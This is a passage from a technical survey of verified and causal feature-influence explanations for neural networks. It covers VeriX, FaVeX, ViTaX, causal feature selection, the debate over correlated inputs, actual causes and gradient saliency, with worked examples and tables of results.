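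The features left out of the explanation form a set $B$ whose influence $L_B(x)$ is at most $\delta$ within the allowed range. The explanation is optimal if moving any one of its features into $B$ would raise this influence above $\delta$. Moving several of them would also raise it above $\delta$, because influence never falls as a set grows.

With the full range and a tolerance of 1, the explanation in the example network is $x_1$ and $x_3$. Only $x_2$ can be left out, because its influence is 0.3 and leaving out either of the others as well would raise the combined influence to at least 1.9. If each feature can move by only 0.1, all three together can change the output by at most 0.7, so the explanation is empty. An empty explanation means that the input is robust within that range, though larger changes to the features may still affect the output.

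An input can have several optimal explanations. With a tolerance of 2 and the full range, $x_1$ alone is one, because $x_2$ and $x_3$ together can change the output by only 1.9. The pair $x_2$ and $x_3$ is another, because $x_1$ can change the output by exactly 2. This second explanation includes $x_2$, the least influential of the three features, and omits $x_1$, the most influential.

The proof shows only that the features outside the explanation don't matter as long as the explanation stays fixed, so Wu and colleagues' term for them, "irrelevant", is too strong. In the OR function with both inputs on, for example, either input alone is an optimal explanation, and the other then counts as irrelevant.

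### The VeriX procedure

VeriX, the system that Wu and colleagues built, finds an optimal explanation by considering each feature once:

1. Rank the features from least to most sensitive, and start with an empty explanation $A$ and an empty set $B$ of free features.
2. Take the next feature in the ranking. Use a verifier to check whether changing it and everything in $B$, each by up to $\epsilon$, can break the tolerance while all other features keep their values.
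3. If the verifier proves that this is impossible, add the feature to $B$.
4. If the verifier finds an input that breaks the tolerance, add the feature to $A$ and keep that input as a counterfactual, an example of how the prediction could have been different.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no features remain.

In an illustration with nine features, features 4, 5 and 8 go into $A$ and form the explanation, while the other six go into $B$. Each of these three comes with a counterfactual, which gives a lower bound on the influence of that feature together with the free ones.

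To measure a feature's sensitivity in step 1, VeriX changes the feature to a single other value and records the change in the output. The new value can be zero (deletion) or the feature's upper limit minus its current value $v$ (reversal), which turns a black pixel white. Wu and colleagues use reversal for handwritten digits because deletion would not change most background pixels, which are already zero.

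The ranking affects the size of the explanation but not its validity. In the example network with a tolerance of 2, deleting either $x_1$ or $x_3$ has no effect, so deletion can't rank one above the other. If the procedure frees $x_1$ first, it returns the larger explanation, $x_2$ and $x_3$. Reversing $x_1$ changes the output by 0.4, reversing $x_2$ changes it by 0.3, and reversing $x_3$ has no effect. With this ranking, the procedure frees $x_3$ and $x_2$ first and returns $x_1$ alone. Finding the smallest of all optimal explanations usually takes too much computation, so a good ranking is a faster substitute.

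On MNIST, with changes of up to 5%, the average explanation had 181 pixels when VeriX used its sensitivity ranking and 294 when it used a random one. Each image took about three minutes. On traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset, with changes of up to 0.5%, the averages were 357 and 384 pixels, and each image took about 14 minutes. The explanations for digits included many background pixels. To classify a "2", for example, the network also relied on certain pixels being black, since white ones there would suggest a "0" or a "3".

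Wu and colleagues also compare VeriX with Anchors, which selects segments of an image but offers no proof. They replaced everything outside each Anchors explanation with parts of other images, 1,000 times per image. The prediction stayed the same every time for only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic sign explanations. They list VeriX as 100% robust, but its proofs cover changes of 5% or 0.5%, which are much smaller than replacing the background, so the comparison doesn't show how VeriX explanations would do in the same test.

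### Smaller explanations in less time

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an improved version called VeriX+. For each feature, it computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score as that feature alone varies by up to $\epsilon$, instead of trying a single replacement value. Features with the highest lower bounds come first, which amounts to ranking features, from smallest to largest, by an upper bound on how far each could lower the score by itself.

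VeriX+ also tests features in batches. If a whole batch can vary together without exceeding the tolerance, every feature in it is free, and the verifier has been called only once. Otherwise the algorithm splits the batch in half and continues. The explanation is the same as with one-by-one testing because the ranking doesn't change. Batches help most when the explanation is small. If all of 1,024 features were in the explanation, the batch method would need 1,535 calls instead of 1,024.

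A third change applies to classifiers with many classes, where each check has to rule out every other class. VeriX+ starts with the highest-scoring of these because they are the most likely to overtake the predicted class, and the check ends as soon as one does.

The table compares average explanation sizes and times for VeriX and for VeriX+ with batches and the new ranking:

| Network | VeriX | VeriX+ |
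| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 106 pixels, 439 s | 101 pixels, 42 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 569 pixels, 1,898 s | 356 pixels, 251 s |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), convolutional | 665 pixels, 1,617 s | 554 pixels, 371 s |
| Aircraft position on a taxiway, transformer | 150 pixels, 749 s | 91 pixels, 378 s |
| Film reviews, transformer | 20 tokens, 161 s | 15 tokens, 37 s |

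Changes of up to 5% were allowed for the digits and 1% for the other images. The film review averages exclude reviews whose explanations had 50 tokens or more, and the guarantee covers only small shifts in the numbers that represent each word. In one example, fixing "intelligent" and "movies" guarantees that such shifts for the other words won't flip the predicted sentiment. Replacing one of those other words could be a much larger change, which the proof doesn't cover.

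The size of an explanation can help detect inputs unlike the training data. Wu and colleagues gave photographs and traffic signs to a network trained on digits and found that the explanations were larger than those for digits. A detector based on explanation size ranked a random traffic sign as more foreign than a random digit 98% of the time, and a random photograph 93% of the time. They also state that the method does not scale to current large models, including language models.

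### When the verifier runs out of time

Each call to the verifier has a time limit, and VeriX adds a feature to the explanation if the verifier can't decide about it. The guarantee for the free features still holds, but the explanation may be larger than necessary. Replacing the complete verifier with a quick one that often fails to decide increased the average size of explanations for digits from 181 to 331 pixels.

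On larger networks, every input in an explanation may be there only because the verifier timed out. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) tried the standard procedure on a network with about 230,000 ReLUs. After four hours per digit, the average explanation had 452 pixels, and the verifier had found no counterfactual for any of them.

Their system, FaVeX, can instead sort the features into three groups. Invariants are features that the verifier has proved free. Counterfactuals are features for which it has found an input that changes the prediction. Unknowns are features on which it timed out. Unlike VeriX, FaVeX lets the unknowns keep varying in later checks, which gives the verifier more room to find counterfactuals. These are the averages with the new definition:

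| Network and data | Counterfactuals | Unknowns | Time | Time with the standard definition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24,600 ReLUs, digits | 160 | 94 | 613 s | 2,690 s |
| 24,600 ReLUs, photographs | 210 | 252 | 1,151 s | 8,984 s |
| 230,000 ReLUs, digits | 207 | 249 | 4,447 s | 14,318 s |
| 230,000 ReLUs, photographs | 467 | 266 | 6,533 s | 25,487 s |

The standard definition produced no counterfactuals in any of these four cases. The averages cover ten images for the smaller network and only three for the larger one. Counting both groups, the explanations were less than 3% larger than the standard ones.

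The evidence for each counterfactual feature shows only that the prediction can change when that feature varies together with all the invariants and unknowns. The verifier never ruled out that the unknowns could change the prediction without that feature, so the evidence is weaker than De Palma and colleagues suggest when they describe the counterfactual features as clearly decisive.

The paper's nine-feature example, a small network trained on breast cancer data, shows how this can happen. The standard procedure proves that feature 8 can vary freely along with features 1 to 5. In the new procedure, feature 7, an unknown, also varies, so the verifier finds a counterfactual and the procedure adds feature 8 to the explanation. This conflicts with the formal definition, which requires that no feature in the explanation could be added to the invariants and still pass the verifier. The guarantee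 for the invariants still holds, but the explanation includes a feature that could have been left out.

FaVeX also speeds up the standard procedure on small networks. It saves the most time in the search for counterfactuals, which starts from the closest near miss in the previous check and varies only the newly added feature. On a network with 100 ReLUs trained on traffic signs, FaVeX took 30 seconds on average, compared with 477 seconds for the batch method of VeriX+, and its explanations were the same size. De Palma and colleagues ran both methods with the same verifier, so the difference in time comes from the algorithm.

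### Guarantees against one chosen class

Misreading a stop sign as a speed limit of 60 is more dangerous than misreading it as "no passing", but an ordinary verified explanation treats all wrong classes alike. The ViTaX system of Wang and colleagues lets the user choose one class to guard against.

ViTaX ranks the pixels by how sensitive the chosen class's score is to each one, from most to least. It then looks for the largest number of top-ranked pixels for which the verifier can prove that the chosen class's score stays below the original class's score under any change of up to $\epsilon$ in those pixels. Since adding pixels can only widen the range of outputs, a binary search finds this number in about ten verifier calls for an MNIST image, whereas VeriX needs one call per pixel.

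ViTaX reports the features that may vary, whereas VeriX reports those that must stay fixed. The ViTaX proof holds all other features fixed, so it doesn't cover changes to them. In the OR function with both inputs on, for example, ViTaX could report $x_1$ as safe to change, although changing both inputs flips the output. The published experiments also checked only the original class and the chosen one, so the network could still have predicted a third class.

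Wang and colleagues report that ViTaX finds sets of 121 pixels for digits and 31 for traffic signs, compared with 472 and 765 for VeriX, and they treat the smaller sets as better. The sizes aren't comparable, because a smaller set leaves more pixels free to vary in VeriX but fewer in ViTaX. An approximate verifier produced sets of 111 pixels where an exact one produced 130. They suggest that the approximation forces the search towards more critical features, but a simpler explanation is that the approximate verifier could prove less. Running time fell from 700 seconds to 12 for digits and from 1,536 to 47 for traffic signs.

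### Learning which inputs to select

In *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian look for the $k$ parts of an image that together have the greatest causal effect. Exhaustive search can't find these parts, so they train a second network, the selector, to choose $k$ patches of each image, such as squares of 4 × 4 pixels.

Their measure of causal strength is based on relative entropy, which quantifies how far apart two probability distributions are. One cuts the connections from the selected patches to the output, feeds the output independent random values in their place, and measures how much the distribution changes. If the patches don't influence one another, this equals the conditional mutual information

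$$I(X_S; Y \mid X_{-S}) = H(Y \mid X_{-S}) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where $X_S$ is the selected patches, $X_{-S}$ the rest of the image and $Y$ the predicted class. The last term doesn't depend on the selection. The best selection is therefore the one whose removal leaves the most uncertainty about the class.

Estimating that uncertainty properly would require averaging over everything the missing patches might have contained. Panda and colleagues instead set the selected patches to zero and run the classifier once. In effect, the selector learns to find the $k$ patches whose zeroing most weakens the original prediction. Choosing patches is a yes-or-no operation and has no gradient, so during training they replace it with a smooth random approximation.

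Both assumptions are doubtful for images. Neighbouring patches are usually related, since a stroke that leaves one patch tends to enter the next. Zero is also a poor replacement value for digits because it means black. The strokes that would turn a 3 into an 8 would go in areas that are already black, where setting pixels to zero changes nothing. VeriX can include such areas in its explanations because it also considers making them lighter.

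The tests used pairs of classes: the digits 3 and 8, T-shirts and shoes, and birds and trucks. One measure was how often the classifier made the same prediction when given only the selected patches. The other was the predicted probability with those patches minus the probability with $k$ random patches. L2X, an earlier method, also learns to select patches but doesn't use a causal measure.

| Images | Selected | Same prediction: causal selector | Same prediction: L2X | Gain over random patches: causal selector | Gain over random patches: L2X |
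| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 4 patches | 95.3% | 94.2% | 0.351 | 0.318 |
| T-shirts and shoes | 6 patches | 95.6% | 96.3% | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| Birds and trucks | 20% of pixels | 60.0% | 51.0% | 0.078 | −0.017 |

The differences on the first two datasets are small. On birds and trucks, 60% agreement is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common classes.

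The selector is also trained to find patches whose removal hurts the prediction, but both measures test it by keeping those patches and removing everything else. The two criteria can favour different features. For example, if both inputs to an OR function are on, keeping just one preserves the output, but removing just one has no effect. A more direct test would blank the selected patches and compare the damage with that from blanking $k$ random ones.

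A trained selector needs only one run per image and no verifier, so it can handle networks far too large for VeriX. But it only estimates which set of patches matters most when the replacement is black, and it doesn't limit how much the unselected patches could change the output. For the digits in the first table of this comparison, VeriX+ took 42 seconds per image to prove such a limit for every combination of changes up to 5%. To check a learned selection in the same way, one could let all the unselected patches vary and use a verifier to compute an upper bound on their joint influence. Searching over other values for the selected patches would give a lower bound on the joint influence of those patches.

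## Inputs that depend on one another

Changing one feature while holding the others fixed can create an input that would never occur. For example, Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that testing how much pregnancy status matters in a model that also includes gender requires predictions for pregnant men. The training data contain no such people, so training did nothing to make the model's output for them sensible. This problem is worse for a maximum than for an average, because a search for the largest change will select such inputs whenever their outputs are extreme.

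### Whether impossible inputs should count

Hooker and Mentch criticise permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures how much worse the predictions get. They simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, with a weight of 1 on each of the first five. For a network with 20 hidden units trained on 2,000 records, permutation importance ranked the features correctly when they were independent. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked them above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. For a linear model, the ranking stayed correct despite the correlation.

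They attribute this to extrapolation. Shuffling creates inputs that combine high values of one correlated feature with low values of the other, and the training data contain almost no such inputs. A linear model extends the same plane into this nearly empty region, but a flexible model can predict almost any value there. The network's response curves also varied more from one simulated dataset to the next when the features were correlated. A large maximal influence found in such a region could therefore disappear if someone retrained the network on similar data.

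Janzing and colleagues argue the opposite, that the other features should keep their usual distribution when one is set. They tested this on linear models, where a feature's contribution is its weight times its distance from its mean. Averaging without conditioning came closer to this contribution than conditional averaging did, on both simulated data and smartphone recordings of human activity.

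Neither experiment settles the dispute, because each assumes its own side's definition of a correct score. Hooker and Mentch compare the importance scores with the process that generated the data, while Janzing and colleagues compare them with the model's weights. Linear models also avoid the extrapolation problem, as Hooker and Mentch prove. If a network responds strongly to a feature in a region without data, a large influence there correctly describes the network but is misleading about the data.

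*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the same split in the literature on dividing a prediction among features. Some researchers want to credit a feature the function never uses if it carries information about features the function does use, while others call this paradoxical. The paper finds serious difficulties on both sides, because conditioning requires a model of how the features are related and intervening produces inputs unlike the training data.

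Whether to include impossible combinations of inputs depends on the purpose. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) recommends ignoring the dependence between features when explaining the model, and respecting it when explaining the larger system that the model describes. Impossible inputs belong in a security test, since an attacker or a faulty form can produce a record of a pregnant man. They also belong in a proof that a network never uses an applicant's sex. They matter much less for estimating what would have happened if an applicant had earned more.

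### Ways to exclude unrealistic inputs

The simplest remedy is to allow only small changes to each feature's current value. This assumes that inputs close to a real one are realistic, and it excludes large but ordinary changes.

A rule about combinations of inputs is more precise. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_3$ in the example network are never more than 0.2 apart. At the input $(0.4, 0.02, 0.5)$, $x_1$ can rise only to 0.7, so its local influence falls from 2 to 0.8. Its global influence falls from 4 to 1.6. Such a rule is easy to add to the optimisation problem for $G_i$ because it takes only two linear constraints on each copy of the network. But the auditor has to know the rule, and it has to hold for every real input.

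Conditional sampling learns the dependence from data instead. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, do this in four steps:

1. Convert every feature to a bell-curve scale, matching quantile to quantile.
2. Predict the chosen feature from the others.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the records and add them back to the predictions.
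4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

They prove that the new records follow the original distribution if the data have a Gaussian copula, meaning that the features depend on one another only through correlations on the bell-curve scale. Without the conversion, some new records in their illustration still fell outside the range of the data.

This method requires a cutoff when we take a maximum, but not when we take an average. A Gaussian copula gives every combination of values some probability, however small, so without a cutoff the maximum is the same as before. With a correlation of 0.95, the strength used in the paper's illustration, the local influence of $x_1$ is 0.92 if we allow the middle 95% of its values given $x_3$, 1.16 for the middle 99%, and 1.39 for the middle 99.9%.

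Conditioning can also hide a feature that the network uses. If two features are always equal, fixing one fixes the other, so both have a conditional influence of zero. This holds even for $\frac{1}{2}x_1 + \frac{1}{2}x_2$, which depends on both. Borgonovo and colleagues say that such measures capture only the information unique to a feature. This makes them suitable for selecting variables, but they would be a poor way to check whether a network uses a protected characteristic.

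For images or text, a generative model, which learns to produce realistic examples, could replace the copula. Borgonovo and colleagues use a simpler, related method called knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that imitate their joint distribution. Using a generative model assumes that it has learned the distribution correctly, including rare cases. If it has not, it may exclude real inputs or admit impossible ones, and the measured influence will be wrong for reasons unrelated to the network being tested.

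Another of their strategies builds on accumulated local effects, a method that moves each record's feature only to the ends of a narrow interval around its value. Averaging the resulting changes in output within each interval and adding up the averages gives a curve. Every input tested is close to a real one, but there may not be any single input whose output can change by the curve's total height. If $x_1$ and $x_3$ are always equal, the curve for $x_1$ in the example network rises by 2, although $x_1$ can never change by itself in such data.

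A causal model of the inputs lets the other features respond to the change. This table compares the results for $x_1$ at the usual input:

| Treatment of the other inputs | What it assumes | Largest change from $x_1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held fixed, full range | Every combination counts | 2 |
| Held fixed, $x_1$ moves by at most 0.1 | Nearby inputs are realistic | 0 |
| Held fixed, $x_1$ and $x_3$ at most 0.2 apart | The rule has no exceptions | 0.8 |
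| Held fixed, middle 99% of the copula | The fitted distribution and cutoff are right | 1.16 |
| Allowed to respond, $x_3 = \min(1, x_1 + 0.1)$ | The causal law is right | 4 |

### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of a feature is the change in the output when it moves and the other inputs stay fixed. The total effect also includes changes in any inputs that the feature causes. The local influence $L_i(x)$ is therefore a direct maximal influence, and its total counterpart is

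$$T_i(x) = \max_{v \in A_i} \left| f(v,\; x_{-i}(v)) - f(x) \right|,$$

where $x_{-i}(v)$ stands for the values that the other features take after $\text{do}(x_i = v)$, with everything else about the case unchanged.

The direct maximal influence of $x_1$ in the example is 2, but its total maximal influence also depends on how $x_3$ changes with $x_1$, even though the network stays the same. Suppose that $x_3 = \min(1, x_1 + 0.1)$, which agrees with the current values $x_1 = 0.4$ and $x_3 = 0.5$. Raising $x_1$ to 1 then also raises $x_3$ to 1, and the output goes from 0.2 to 4.2, so the total maximal influence is 4. If instead $x_3 = \max(0, 0.9 - x_1)$, which also agrees with the current values, $x_3$ falls as $x_1$ rises. The sum $x_1 + x_3$ then never exceeds 1, so the first unit never switches on and the total maximal influence is 0.

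Once we know the causal law, we can compute $T_i$ with the existing method. Both laws in the example are piecewise linear, so we can write them as ReLU units and place them in front of the network. The total influence of $x_1$ is then its direct influence on this larger network.

*Estimation of Interventional Effects of Features on Prediction* (Blöbaum and Shimizu, 2017) looks for the feature with the greatest total effect on a prediction when all the relations are linear. It starts from a causal diagram of the data, in which each arrow has a strength, and adds the prediction as a new variable with an arrow from every feature the model uses. The real target stays in the diagram because it may cause some of the features. Each path from a feature to the prediction contributes the product of the strengths of its arrows, and the feature's total effect is the sum of these contributions.

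A classifier's high weight on a medicine's dose can be misleading if the dose also affects another input. Suppose a health score equals twice the dose minus the heart rate, in suitable units, and each extra unit of the medicine raises the heart rate by 3. The direct effect of one extra unit is 2, but the total effect is $2 - 3 = -1$, so a higher dose lowers the score.

Blöbaum and Shimizu then calculate the value that a feature must take for the average prediction to reach a target. They tested this on 1,000 random diagrams with 70 variables each, trying to move new cases into a chosen class. The share of cases that ended up in that class kept rising with the target when they included the feature's effects on other features, but stayed at about 68% when they ignored them. They also applied the method to real data on 392 cars with complete records. They found that the number of cylinders had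 the strongest influence on predicted fuel economy, and calculated values of eight cylinders for 15 miles per gallon and four for 30. Ignoring the effects on other features produced impossible values, such as a negative number of cylinders.

Blöbaum and Shimizu rank features by how much the prediction changes per unit of the feature, so the ranking depends on the units. To get a maximal influence, we would multiply each slope by the farthest distance the feature can move, but they set no limits on the features' values.

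### Effects that pass through other inputs

An ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, and the ACE method assumes that no input causes another, so the method misses indirect effects. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from fairness in which socioeconomic status should have no direct effect on predicted income but may have an indirect one through education and job role.

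To define the indirect effect of moving a feature from a baseline to a new value, they keep the feature at the baseline and give the inputs it causes the values they would have after the move. They also state that the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which fails when inputs interact. Here are the effects of raising $x_1$ from 0.4 to 1 under the two causal laws:

| Causal law | Direct | Indirect | Total |
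| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_3 = \min(1, x_1 + 0.1)$ | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| $x_3 = \max(0, 0.9 - x_1)$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Reddy and colleagues add connections between the inputs, following a known causal diagram, and train them along with the rest of the network. Each round of training has two phases. In the first, the new connections stay fixed while the other weights change. In the second, the network receives only the inputs that no other input causes, and it computes the rest itself. Training penalizes any difference between these computed values and the data.

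They tested the method on artificial data in which one feature, $W$, affects the outcome only through two others. The average error in the total effects was 0.06, compared with 0.08 for the ACE method and 0.11 for integrated gradients. The gain came mainly from $W$, whose error rose from 0.04 to 0.08 when they removed the connections leading out of it. The evidence from real data is weaker. For the car data, they drew the causal diagram themselves and asked GPT-3.5 to check it, so the "true" effects depend on that diagram. On a lung cancer dataset, the average error was 0.54, but its spread of 0.33 was too large to distinguish it from the 0.56 of *Causal Shapley Values* (2020). That method divides a prediction among the features and credits each for its indirect contributions.

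This approach requires training a new network, so it can't audit one that is already in use. An auditor can calculate the indirect effects on an existing network's output by keeping the causal model outside the network, as Blöbaum and Shimizu do. This contradicts Reddy and colleagues' argument that a network's indirect effects can be determined only if its architecture contains connections between inputs.

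### Actual causes

Strobel, Azeem and Leue also keep the two apart in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*. They use a definition of "actual cause" by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which identifies the features responsible for one particular outcome. A set of features is an actual cause if it meets three conditions:

1. The features had their stated values and the outcome occurred.
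2. Changing those features would have prevented the outcome, possibly while holding some other features at their actual values. The features held in this way are called a contingency.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

The second condition tests a total effect if the contingency is empty, and a direct effect if it holds every other feature fixed. The definition allows the contingency to hold any set of the other features fixed, so a feature can be a cause even if its total effect is zero. For example, under the law $x_3 = \max(0, 0.9 - x_1)$, $x_1$ is an actual cause of the output being below 1, because raising $x_1$ to 1 while holding $x_3$ at 0.5 gives an output of 2.2.

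The main example is a bank's network that rates an applicant as high risk, with a score of 0.66 against a threshold of 0.5. All the features are yes-or-no, and the applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. Removing the high expenses lowers the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Removing the negative cashflow alone doesn't bring the score below the threshold, because in the assumed model this applicant would then acquire unsecured exposure. If unsecured exposure is held at "no", the score falls below the threshold, so negative cashflow is also a cause.

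Searching for every cause is expensive because each feature can be part of the cause, part of the contingency, or free to respond. With $n$ features there are up to $3^n$ arrangements. Strobel and colleagues turn the search into a verification problem as follows:

1. Take a candidate cause, starting with single features, and switch its values. Leave the role of every other feature undecided.
2. Replace the logic of the causal model with arithmetic that agrees with it on 0 and 1. "A and B" becomes $ab$, "A or B" becomes $a + b - ab$, and "not A" becomes $1 - a$.
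3. Use interval propagation to find the range of each feature, and then the range of the network's output, over all the undecided roles.
4. If the outcome persists throughout that range, reject the candidate. If the outcome is absent throughout, the candidate is a cause.
5. Otherwise choose an undecided feature and consider separately the case where it responds and the case where it is held fixed, which is branch and bound.

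The method satisfies the third condition by taking candidates in order of size and skipping any that contain a known cause. It finds every actual cause, and it returned the same causes as exhaustive search on every problem that both completed. It uses plain intervals because tighter bounds took longer to compute and didn't reduce the overall time.

The scaling tests used random causal diagrams, with nine runs for each size and a limit of 180 seconds per run. The times are medians:

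| Features | Strobel and colleagues | Exhaustive search | Heuristic search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4.3 s | 4.2 s | 2.8 s |
| 14 | 5.0 s | 5.4 s | most runs timed out |
| 20 | 5.8 s | 92.0 s | all timed out |
| 24 | 8.1 s | all timed out | all timed out |
| 28 | 34.5 s | all timed out | all timed out |
| 30 | 122.3 s, a third timed out | all timed out | all timed out |
| 34 | all timed out | all timed out | all timed out |

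An integer program, the fourth method in the comparison, timed out on every run with 10 or more features. Network size hardly affected running time. With 10 features, the median stayed between 3.8 and 4.4 seconds for networks of 96 to 8,160 hidden units. The limit is therefore the number of features, and even a small image has hundreds of pixels. Searching only for causes of up to eight features lets the method handle about 38 features, with some successes at 56, but only 59% of the causes in the unrestricted tests were that small.

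Strobel and colleagues also applied the method to a network that selects US food-assistance cases for review. Its inputs are 20 yes-or-no features, and regulations determine ten of them from the other ten. For instance, "has an elderly or disabled member" is true exactly when "has an elderly member" or "has a disabled member" is true. The median number of causes was 23 with these rules and 50 without them. Of the causes found without the rules, 14.9% no longer changed the decision once the dependent features were recalculated. The network was only slightly more accurate than always guessing the more common answer (62.8% against 60.3%), but this doesn't affect the comparison between the two sets of causes.

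Even with a causal model, this search can include impossible inputs. The definition permits setting "has an elderly or disabled member" directly, or holding it at "yes" while removing the only elderly member. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that some causes include features that a caseworker couldn't change in isolation. Users can limit which features may be causes, but the excluded features can still be part of a contingency.

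### When the causal model is wrong

All these results depend on the assumed causal model, and running the network can't reveal an error in it. Suppose the data show $x_3$ closely following $x_1 + 0.1$. If $x_1$ causes $x_3$, the total maximal influence of $x_1$ at the usual input is 4. If $x_3$ causes $x_1$, or something else causes both, then changing $x_1$ doesn't affect $x_3$ and the total is 2. Some methods infer the direction of an arrow from data, but they rely on assumptions of their own. The one Blöbaum and Shimizu use for the cars requires linear relations and noise that doesn't follow a bell curve.

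The published tests, by Strobel and colleagues and by Reddy and colleagues, cover only missing arrows. When Strobel and colleagues deleted every arrow from their random diagrams, the method reported 59% more causes but found only a third of the true ones. About 5% of the reported causes were false. Another 74% did change the outcome but were larger than necessary, because in the true model a smaller change would have spread to the other features. Neither group tested reversed or invented arrows, which could do more damage because they would give a feature effects it doesn't have.

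Even when the causal graph has the right arrows, the result depends on the equations. In the loan example, improving the cashflow gives the applicant unsecured exposure because the model includes a background factor that, for this applicant, reverses whatever the usual rule gives. If the factor could only prevent exposure, improving the cashflow would lower the rating without any contingency.

An auditor who doesn't trust any causal model can still bound the total influence of $x_1$. If $x_1$ can affect only $x_3$, the joint influence of $x_1$ and $x_3$ covers every input that could result from changing $x_1$, provided the resulting values are allowed. That joint influence is 4, so the total influence of $x_1$ is at most 4, however $x_1$ affects $x_3$. If $x_1$ might affect $x_2$ as well, the bound rises to 4.3. To prove such a bound, the auditor needs a verifier and a list of the features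 that $x_1$ might affect, but doesn't need to know how $x_1$ affects them.

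## How gradient saliency differs from maximal influence

A gradient saliency map lists the output's partial derivatives at the current input, and it can rank features in the opposite order from their maximal influence. Computing the map takes one forward pass and one backward pass. Searching for the largest change a feature can cause in the output takes many runs of the network, and proving that no larger change exists requires a verifier.

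### Computing the gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to a large image classifier. Near a given image $I_0$, they approximate the score of class $c$ by a linear function:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

A greyscale pixel's saliency is the absolute value of its entry in $w$. A colour pixel has three entries, and its saliency is the largest of their absolute values. The score is the logit, not the probability.

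The backward pass computes every entry of $w$ at once. For the example network at $(0.4, 0.02, 0.5)$, it works like this:

1. The forward pass gives the three units the sums −0.1, 0.2 and −0.3, so only the second unit is on.
2. The output weights are 4, 1 and −1. Multiplying each by its unit's slope, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it's off, gives 0, 1 and 0.
3. Multiplying these numbers by the input weights and adding them up for each feature gives the gradient: 0 for $x_1$, 10 for $x_2$ and 0 for $x_3$.

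A deeper network repeats the second and third steps for each layer. The amount of computation hardly depends on the number of features. Testing even two values per feature, by contrast, would take about 300,000 runs for an image classifier like VGG-16.

Simonyan and colleagues interpret a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs to change least to affect the score most. They expected such pixels to lie on the object and tested this in a 2013 competition on locating objects in photographs. Their method had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but unlike the winner it learned from image labels alone, without any marked object positions. This result is good evidence that sensitive pixels tend to lie on or near the object, but it gives little information about how far any of those pixels could move the score.

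### Is the gradient causal?

Chattopadhyay and colleagues write that gradients "do not capture the causal influence" of an input on an output. Yet they also show that the gradient is the limit of an individual causal effect:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{\text{ICE}(x_i = x_i + \epsilon;\; x)}{\epsilon}.$$

Setting a feature to a new value is an intervention however small the change $\epsilon$ is, so the gradient is as causal as $L_i(x)$. However, the gradient only measures the effect of very small changes, so it can miss the effects of larger ones.

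Their objection rests partly on the function $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(5, 1000)$. The gradient is 1,000 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$, but they say that $x_2$ contributes more. The example doesn't establish this. Setting either input to zero removes the whole output of 5,000, and which input has more influence depends on the allowed ranges, which the example doesn't give. If both inputs can vary from 0 to 1,000, $x_1$ can raise the output by 995,000, while $x_2$ can only lower it by 5,000, so the gradient ranks them correctly. If $x_1$ can vary only from 4 to 6 and $x_2$ from 0 to 2,000, their influences are 1,000 and 5,000, so the gradient ranks them wrongly.

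They also object that the gradient for one feature depends on the values of the others. A measure for one particular input ought to reflect this dependence, because the true effect of changing the feature also depends on those values. Their strongest objection is that a gradient can be zero in a flat region even though the feature matters elsewhere.

### From slopes to finite changes

If a network is continuous and made of finitely many smooth pieces along feature $i$, as a ReLU network is, the effect of a finite change is the integral of the slope over the distance moved:

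$$f(v, x_{-i}) - f(x) = \int_{x_i}^{v} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(t, x_{-i})\, dt.$$

The local maximal influence is the largest absolute value of this integral for any allowed $v$. Gradient saliency is the absolute value of the integrand at the starting point $t = x_i$. Here are the two measures at the usual input:

| Feature | Gradient | Slope as the feature rises to 1 | $L_i(x)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
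| $x_1$ | 0 | 0 up to 0.5, then 4 | $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ |
| $x_2$ | 10 | 10 up to 0.05, then 0 | $10 \times 0.03 = 0.3$ |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0 up to 0.6, then 4 | $4 \times 0.4 = 1.6$ |

For $x_1$ and $x_3$, the input lies in a flat region next to a steep one, so their gradients are the same as those of a feature the network ignores. For $x_2$, the input lies on a steep slope that soon levels off, so the high gradient applies only over a short distance.

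Both failures occur at ordinary inputs. If all three inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the gradient for $x_1$ is zero at half of all inputs, although changing $x_1$ could affect the output at almost all of them. The gradient for $x_2$ is zero at 95% of inputs, even though lowering $x_2$ to 0 at those inputs would reduce the output by 0.5.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates saturation with the one-input function $f = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though lowering $x$ to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

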